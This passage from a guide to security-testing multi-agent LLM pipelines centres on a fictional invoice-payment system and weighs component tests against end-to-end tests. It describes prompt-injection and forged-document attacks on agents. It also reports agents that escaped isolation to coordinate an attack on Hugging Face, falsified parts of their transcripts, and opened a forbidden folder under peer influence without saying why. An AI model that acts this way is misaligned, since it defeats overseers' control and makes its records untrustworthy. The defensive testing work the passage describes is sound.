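*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if any of them turns failure into success. If a pipeline's results vary between runs, this rule would count too many steps as causes. In the example, 64% of unchanged restarts avoid the payment, so three irrelevant replacements would yield at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.36^3).

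The restart point also affects how often the attack succeeds, because every later step runs again. With the probabilities from the earlier example of spread, a payment follows in 18% of runs restarted before the Reader writes its note, 36% of those restarted before the Checker decides, and 90% of those restarted before the Payer acts. Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which a restart still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. With 100 runs, this rule would blame the Payer, which fails to complete about one transfer in ten, even though getting past the Checker raises the attacker's chances far more. Reporting the rate at every restart point is therefore better.

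Changing one element at a time can mislead when two elements interact. If the Checker approves only when both a note and a second email confirm the account, removing either one stops the payment, so each appears fully responsible. Both appear harmless if either would be enough alone, because removing just one changes nothing. The tester should also remove both together. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility. In a simulated failure that required two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. He validated it only on simulations with known answers, and his demonstrations used imitation tools.

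Replacing an element often reveals more than deleting it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list four kinds of change to what an agent sees. Applied to the Reader's note, the tester could:

- correct the error;
- keep the text but attribute it to someone else, such as the supplier;
- substitute a harmless note of the same length;
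- insert the false note into a run that had no attack.

The second change tests whether the Checker trusts the note because of who wrote it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when only its labelled source was changed, for instance from the model's own thoughts to a tool. The tester can also sample alternatives to a message between agents while keeping everything before it fixed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that does this.

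### Is the replay faithful?

A replay is useful only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five copies of each saved state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

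The tester should compare an unchanged replay with the original run, event by event. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the problem, and so would checking the final results, which were the same in every condition. Exact repetition may be impossible with a hosted model, because its output can vary even at the most predictable setting. In that case, the tester has to compare rates over many runs.

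The restored situation should also be one that could occur in a real run. If the tester deletes the false note after the Checker has already approved the account, the Payer receives an approval that refers to a missing note, which might never happen in practice. To measure the note's full effect, the tester should restart the run from a point before the Reader writes it.

### Failures without an attacker

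Some failures would have occurred without the attack, so a no-attack control runs the pipeline on the same tasks with harmless content. Yao and colleagues examined 100 logs without injections and found that 25 of the 394 recorded steps they could assess (6%) genuinely departed from the user's request.

The control should resemble the attack as closely as possible. Ahad and colleagues paired ten of their attack scenarios with permitted versions, for example by asking for totals instead of individual records. For the invoice pipeline, the counterpart would be an email from the real supplier announcing a real change of bank. If the pipeline also pays this new account without further checks, its weakness is that it accepts new accounts by email, and detecting hidden instructions won't be enough to fix it.

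Agents can also break rules on a large scale without an attacker. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages during a security evaluation in which they should have been isolated from one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks had turned out to be impossible. A no-attack control should therefore include work that the agents can't complete within the rules, such as an invoice with no matching order.

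The incident also showed that agents can interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agent-BOM assumes that nobody can tamper with its records, so the logs, like the test bank's payment record, have to be out of the agents' reach.

The security company Check Point tested how other agents' behaviour affects whether an agent breaks rules. In the test, which its engineer Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, an agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. The agent was supposed to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Some teammates first agreed with the rule and later reported that they had opened the file.

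| Teammates who reversed their position | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 98% |

In a separate series, open persuasion had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from 33% to between 9% and 17%. The agent broke the rule in 98% of runs with reversals and 44% of runs without them. The reversals therefore added 54 percentage points, and the agent would have broken the rule in many of the runs with reversals anyway.

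The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Only the tested agent was a language model, and the researchers wrote all the teammates' messages. This made the comparison well controlled, but it can't show how often real agents would reverse their positions. The researchers also adjusted the task so that the agent broke the rule about half the time, and they don't name the model. Check Point sells a product that blocks such actions.

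In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. An investigator who relied on the agent's account would have missed the teammate's influence. The log therefore has to include every message an agent received before it acted, in order.

### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

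p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the attack fails in all 30 runs after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, as in the earlier clean-up test. How strongly this result supports the fix depends on how often the attack worked before. With a useless fix, the attack would fail in all 30 runs about 0.3% of the time if its earlier success rate was 18%, and about 8% of the time if that rate was 8%.

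The formula assumes independent runs. If a provider returns stored replies to identical prompts, thirty runs may give little more information than one. Thirty runs with the same email also test only that wording, and another may work better. A tester who tries twenty irrelevant changes in counterfactual runs should expect about one to look significant at the 95% level by chance, so any promising result needs fresh runs.

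### Retesting a fix

Suppose the company responds to the theft by having the Checker read the original email whenever a note contains a new account. The tester first repeats the original attack from the beginning, then searches for new emails written with the fix in mind. The Checker now reads strangers' text, so outsiders have a new way to reach the agent that approves invoices.

The tester also has to look for other routes to the same effect. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one step doesn't protect a system if another route remains open, since an attack may enter at one point, persist in memory and gain authority somewhere else. Working backward from the transfer, the tester might find these routes:

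| Route to a payment into an unapproved account | Does the fix block it? |
|---|---|
| A reworded email | Only if the Checker recognises it |
| An employee tells the Planner about a new account | No, because there is no email to read |
| A false entry from before the fix | Perhaps, if the original email still exists |
| A false error in the bank's reply gives the Payer another account | No, because the Checker has already finished |

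A supplier register in the payment tool would block all four, as long as every payment goes through the tool and the attacker can't change the register. The tester would then have to attack the procedure for adding accounts to the register.

Each route needs its own runs because an attacker who finds the weakest one won't use the others. If the tester makes 30 attempts on each of the four routes and none succeeds, the average success rate over all 120 runs is probably below about 2.5%, but any single route could still succeed almost 10% of the time.

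The retest should include ordinary invoices and genuine changes of bank, because a Checker that rejects every new account would stop the theft but also leave honest suppliers unpaid. The tester can then remove the fix and run the original attack again. If the attack still fails, something else has changed, such as the provider's model, and the fix may not be what stopped the attack. Investigators of real incidents face a similar problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

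## Dividing effort between component and end-to-end tests

Running the whole pipeline for every retest soon uses up a budget, so a tester has to decide what to check with smaller tests. A component test of the Reader calls one model, needs no test bank and is easy to repeat after a change. A false note in this test also shows that the Reader failed, whereas if a complete run ends with a payment to the attacker, the tester still has to find the cause.

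End-to-end tests can reveal failures that don't appear when each agent is tested alone, such as the large payment that the Planner split into instalments. But they test the later agents less often. With the probabilities used earlier to illustrate spread, a poisoned email gets past the Reader in half of all runs and past the Checker in a fifth of all runs, so a hundred runs would test the Checker about 50 times and the Payer about 20 times.

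### A strong orchestrator with a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied a failure that a test of the orchestrator alone would miss. They asked agents two-choice questions about 180 invented facts. The answers were in a folder of files, where they had planted forged records beside the genuine one. A careful reader could notice two flaws in each forgery: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. They counted a failure when an agent that answered correctly without the forgery gave the forgery's answer after it was added.

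They used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Either the orchestrator searched the folder itself, or it relied on a report from a subagent. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheaper subagents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. One attack used a note signed by a senior archivist, and another used five forged documents of different kinds. These are the failure rates:

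| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Cheaper model answers alone | Orchestrator relies on the cheaper model | Orchestrator relies on a model as strong as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Code, five forgeries | 1% | 76% | 42% | 0% |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0% | 32% | 24% | 1% |

The third column shows that a component test of the cheaper model would have found this weakness, although the paper's subtitle describes the break as appearing only in a multi-agent system. The tester only had to pick the agent that reads the files. The end-to-end test showed how much the orchestrator corrected. With five forgeries, the complete system failed much less often than its weakest agent did alone, so the claim that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is too strong.

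A component test also predicts the failure rate better than it predicts which cases will fail. With the archivist's note, Claude Code failed on 20 facts, and Haiku had answered 15 of those correctly alone. This may be partly because the orchestrator wrote its own instructions for the subagent, usually asking for a summary instead of a choice between two answers. A component test should therefore use the instructions that the agent receives in the pipeline.

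The abstract reports that strong orchestrators almost never failed alone in over 1,000 trials, but this result covers only selected forgeries. When the forgery was a plain correction notice, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted it in 96% of cases without any subagent, and Opus 5 in 17%. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate by removing Claude Code's file tools and instructing Codex to delegate. In ordinary use, an orchestrator might open the file itself. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking a claim takes one search.

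### What the handoff removed

In the test with five forgeries, the orchestrator, Opus 5, noticed the forged file's missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the file itself. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 accepted the false answer 22% of the time when the report mentioned the problem and 64% of the time when it didn't. Even with the warning, Opus 5 did far worse than when it read the file itself.

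The result for the archivist's note was less clear. The orchestrator failed after 7% of the reports with a warning and 13% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A test at this handoff should therefore record both what the report leaves out and what the next agent does with the report, because a tester who only counts missing warnings could fix the wrong thing.

In a separate simulation, five strong models received only another agent's report. When an attacker had fooled that agent, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases, but none of them was wrong when given the original source. A model without the source could hardly have done better, so the result is better evidence about what agents should pass on than about the models' judgement.

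### Eighteen models and two kinds of falsehood

Wang and Mannby also tested 18 models in a simulated setting. Each model first answered from the true text. It then met either a forged document or another agent's bare assertion that the answer was different. The table shows how often some of the models switched to the wrong answer:

| Model | After a forged document | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
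| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 13% |

Across all 18 models, the Spearman correlation between the two columns was −0.76, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Models that were better at resisting forged documents therefore tended to be worse at resisting bare assertions.

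A tester who used only forged documents would prefer Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5, but one who used only assertions would prefer Sonnet. Neither test can replace the other, so a component test has to deliver the falsehood in the way the agent would receive it in the pipeline. In the invoice pipeline, the Reader needs tests with emails and web pages, and the Checker needs tests with notes from the Reader. The label on a message can also matter. Models accepted one fabricated report in 85% of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, but in 46% of 39 trials when the same words arrived as a message from a peer.

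The correlation does not hold for every model. Llama 3.3 70B resisted both kinds of falsehood fairly well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was vulnerable to both. Several of the 18 models also come from the same developers, so they are not independent observations. Much of the pattern may reflect a difference between recent large models and older or smaller ones.

The experiments also gave conflicting results on which model reads documents more carefully. Opus 5 accepted the forgery far more often than Haiku in the simulation, but far less often in the folder of files. In the simulation, the researchers manipulated the model's evidence after its first answer, while in the folder the genuine record was still available to check. A component test that prevents an agent from checking a claim may therefore lead a company to choose the wrong model.

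Repeats matter in component tests too. When the researchers measured the same fact twice, the two results disagreed in 13% of 3,652 pairs.

### Faults that a direct check can find

Some serious faults don't depend on what a model believes. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which the chipmaker published in July 2026, describes six months of attacks by its red team on various agents, mostly ones connected to a chat service. The same four faults kept recurring in the agents that the team managed to exploit. A tester can look for each of them without a full attack:

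| Fault | What the red team found | A direct check in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access control | Agents that held individual users' credentials accepted requests from anyone on the internal network | Send the Planner a request from an account with no right to use it |
| Code execution | Agents could run commands, or write to files that other programs would run | Try to save a harmless script where the company's software would run it |
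| Open network access | Agents could connect to outside machines | Try to reach an outside server from the Reader's machine |
| Exposed secrets | Access tokens were stored as plain text in files and command histories | Search the agents' machines for the bank's access key |

These checks examine ordinary software, so they usually give the same answer every time and show what to fix. They are also worth doing because the controls they test can limit the damage after an attacker has fooled a model, as authorisation did when the Validator was compromised.

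A system that passes one check still needs the others. Where a company had restricted network access, the red team had to work through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But the team could still persuade some agents, in small steps, to reveal secrets in the chat.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often it found each fault. The post is also weak evidence that interaction failures are rarer than these four faults, because it is mainly about individual agents and because a team that has already found a password has little reason to look for a subtler weakness in a handoff between agents.

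### A budget of 400 units

A simple model shows how the two kinds of test compete for money. All its figures are illustrative. The tester has 400 units and wants to find two faults, one local to a component and one that appears only through interaction. A component trial costs 1 unit and finds the local fault with probability 0.05. An end-to-end trial costs 10 units and finds the local fault with probability 0.02 and the interaction fault with probability 0.05. With c component trials and e end-to-end trials, all independent:

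P(local fault found) = 1 − 0.95^c × 0.98^e

P(interaction fault found) = 1 − 0.95^e

c + 10e = 400

| Units for component / end-to-end trials | Local fault found | Interaction fault found | Faults missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 0 | Almost 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 200 / 200 | Almost 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 100 / 300 | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 60 / 340 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0 / 400 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

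Moving the first 60 units from end-to-end trials to component trials raises the chance of finding the local fault from 0.55 to 0.98 and lowers the chance of finding the interaction fault only from 0.87 to 0.83. Further component trials barely improve the chance of finding the local fault. The 60/340 split is best if both faults are equally serious, but 100/300 is almost as good, so the tester doesn't need to know the probabilities exactly.

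Severity changes the best split less than one might expect. The best split is 20/380 if missing the interaction fault would cost the company ten times as much as missing the local one, and 110/290 if the reverse is true.

The price of an end-to-end trial has a larger effect. Suppose the tester spends 300 units on these trials, and a faster way to reset the notebook and the test bank cuts the price of each to 5 units. The chance of finding the interaction fault rises from 0.79 to 0.95. If a trial costs 40 units, the same budget covers only seven, and the chance falls to 0.30. Work on the test environment may therefore help more than a better split. A cost ratio of ten is not extreme. In Wang and Mannby's study, a trial in which an agent searched the files cost 27 to 28 cents on average, compared with about 2 cents across all 58,589 trials.

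The model is too optimistic, partly because it treats the location of the local fault as known. If the fault could be in any of four agents and each component trial examines one of them, 100 units cover only 25 trials per agent, and the chance of finding the fault with the 100/300 split falls from 0.997 to 0.85. The best split then gives about 120 units to component trials, twice as many as when the location is known.

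It also leaves out the effort spent on diagnosis. If the tester sets aside 100 of the 300 end-to-end units for counterfactual runs, 20 trials remain for the search, and the chance of finding the interaction fault is 0.64.

Dependence between trials can do more harm than either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the tester's emails can trigger the interaction fault. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance of triggering it. The average chance per trial is still 5%, but 30 trials now find the fault with probability 0.48 instead of 0.79, and ten more trials add only about one percentage point. The tester would do better to spend the money for those ten trials on a different kind of attack.

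### An order of work

The model supports starting with cheap tests and keeping most of the money for complete runs. The first tests are permission checks, in which the tester calls the payment tool directly with an unregistered account, an approval for another invoice or an unsigned payment above 5,000 euros. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit security project, likewise recommends sending such calls to the software that controls access without going through a language model. It also advises testing each control under normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise the tester can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. If the payment tool accepts any account, the company should fix that before paying for complete runs, many of which would only rediscover the same fault.

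The tester can next test the handoffs between agents. For example, connecting the Reader and the Checker without the other two agents shows whether a poisoned email leads to a false approval. Suppose each paired trial takes 3 units and has the same 5% chance of exposing an interaction fault as a complete run. Thirty trials then take 90 units and find the fault with probability 0.79, while complete runs would take 300 units to reach the same probability. The saving depends on choosing the right pair, and a paired test can't find a fault that needs a third agent. A good pair to test first is a cheap model that reads outside material and the stronger model that receives its output.

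End-to-end attacks should then concentrate on the routes that could do the most damage. In a large pipeline, testers can use the methods for ranking locations to choose them. OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging the severity of findings by how much the agents can do without approval, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. These criteria can also help testers choose routes before testing. In the invoice pipeline, testers should try routes that end in a transfer before routes that end in a wrong note. Some runs should still go to low-ranked routes. Each successful attack can also be turned into a test of the handoff where it got through, which takes less effort to run.

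The last part is retesting after changes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that changing an agent's prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. The company can repeat the permission checks after every change, and the handoff tests whenever either agent involved changes. It should also do complete runs when it introduces a new model or connection.

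Retests need their own budget. Thirty complete runs without a successful attack would use 300 units, three quarters of the original budget, and the true success rate could still be about 10%. If the tester has traced the fault to one handoff, they can save units by restarting most of these runs from a saved state just before that handoff and keeping a few complete runs to catch new side effects.

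### How published guidance divides the work

The published guides agree that testers need both kinds of test, but they give little help with how much of each to run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) that teams test isolated model behaviour, complete workflows and the dependencies between agents. According to an outside summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide has 12 categories of threat and four phases: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Testers rank their findings by severity in the analysis phase, which helps a company decide what to repair first, but by then they have spent the testing budget. The order of work above uses severity earlier, to choose which attacks to run.

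OWASP (2025) lists insecure communication between agents and cascading failures as separate entries in its top ten risks for agentic applications, so testers who follow the list must also test how agents interact. OWASP AI Exchange gives more guidance on dividing effort. It tells testers to decide in advance which layers of the system they will test and how deeply, and to report every untested threat category as a finding. But it doesn't explain how to choose between another hundred tool calls and another ten complete runs. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to OWASP's newer manual for red-teaming generative AI, describes a last phase in which successful attacks become regression tests that the developer repeats automatically after each change.

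Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover 193 multi-agent threats. They did not use the frameworks to test a pipeline, so the scores don't measure how well each one helps find faults. OWASP's agentic initiative came first with 65.3%. That figure is probably an average score as a percentage of the maximum, because the researchers also report that no framework covered a majority of any threat category.

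Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute divide testing into stages by how much harm a failure could do. A company starts with simplified simulations, then uses a realistic but isolated sandbox, then a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, it investigates any result that conflicts with earlier ones before going further. These stages complement the order of work above, which takes place mostly in the sandbox. The approach also covers failures that testing one agent can't reveal, such as several agents built on similar models making the same mistake. But it is mainly about unreliable agents within one organisation, so a company that expects outside attackers needs to add more attacks to its tests.

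They also suggest estimating the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the rate in simulation by a safety factor. If none of 30 simulated attacks succeeds, the observed failure rate is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The tester would have to apply the factor to the upper confidence limit, about 10%, instead.

None of these studies or guides directly tests a rule for allocating effort. To do so, researchers could plant known local and interaction faults in copies of a pipeline, then give several teams the same budget but different rules for spending it. The teams shouldn't know which faults to expect, and the experiment would need several pipelines, since the best split depends on how many faults of each kind there are. In a real pipeline, those numbers are unknown before testing starts, so the tester can begin with a split such as 100/300 and shift the budget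 towards the tests that are still finding new faults. However, a run of attacks that finds nothing new may only mean that the attacks are too similar.
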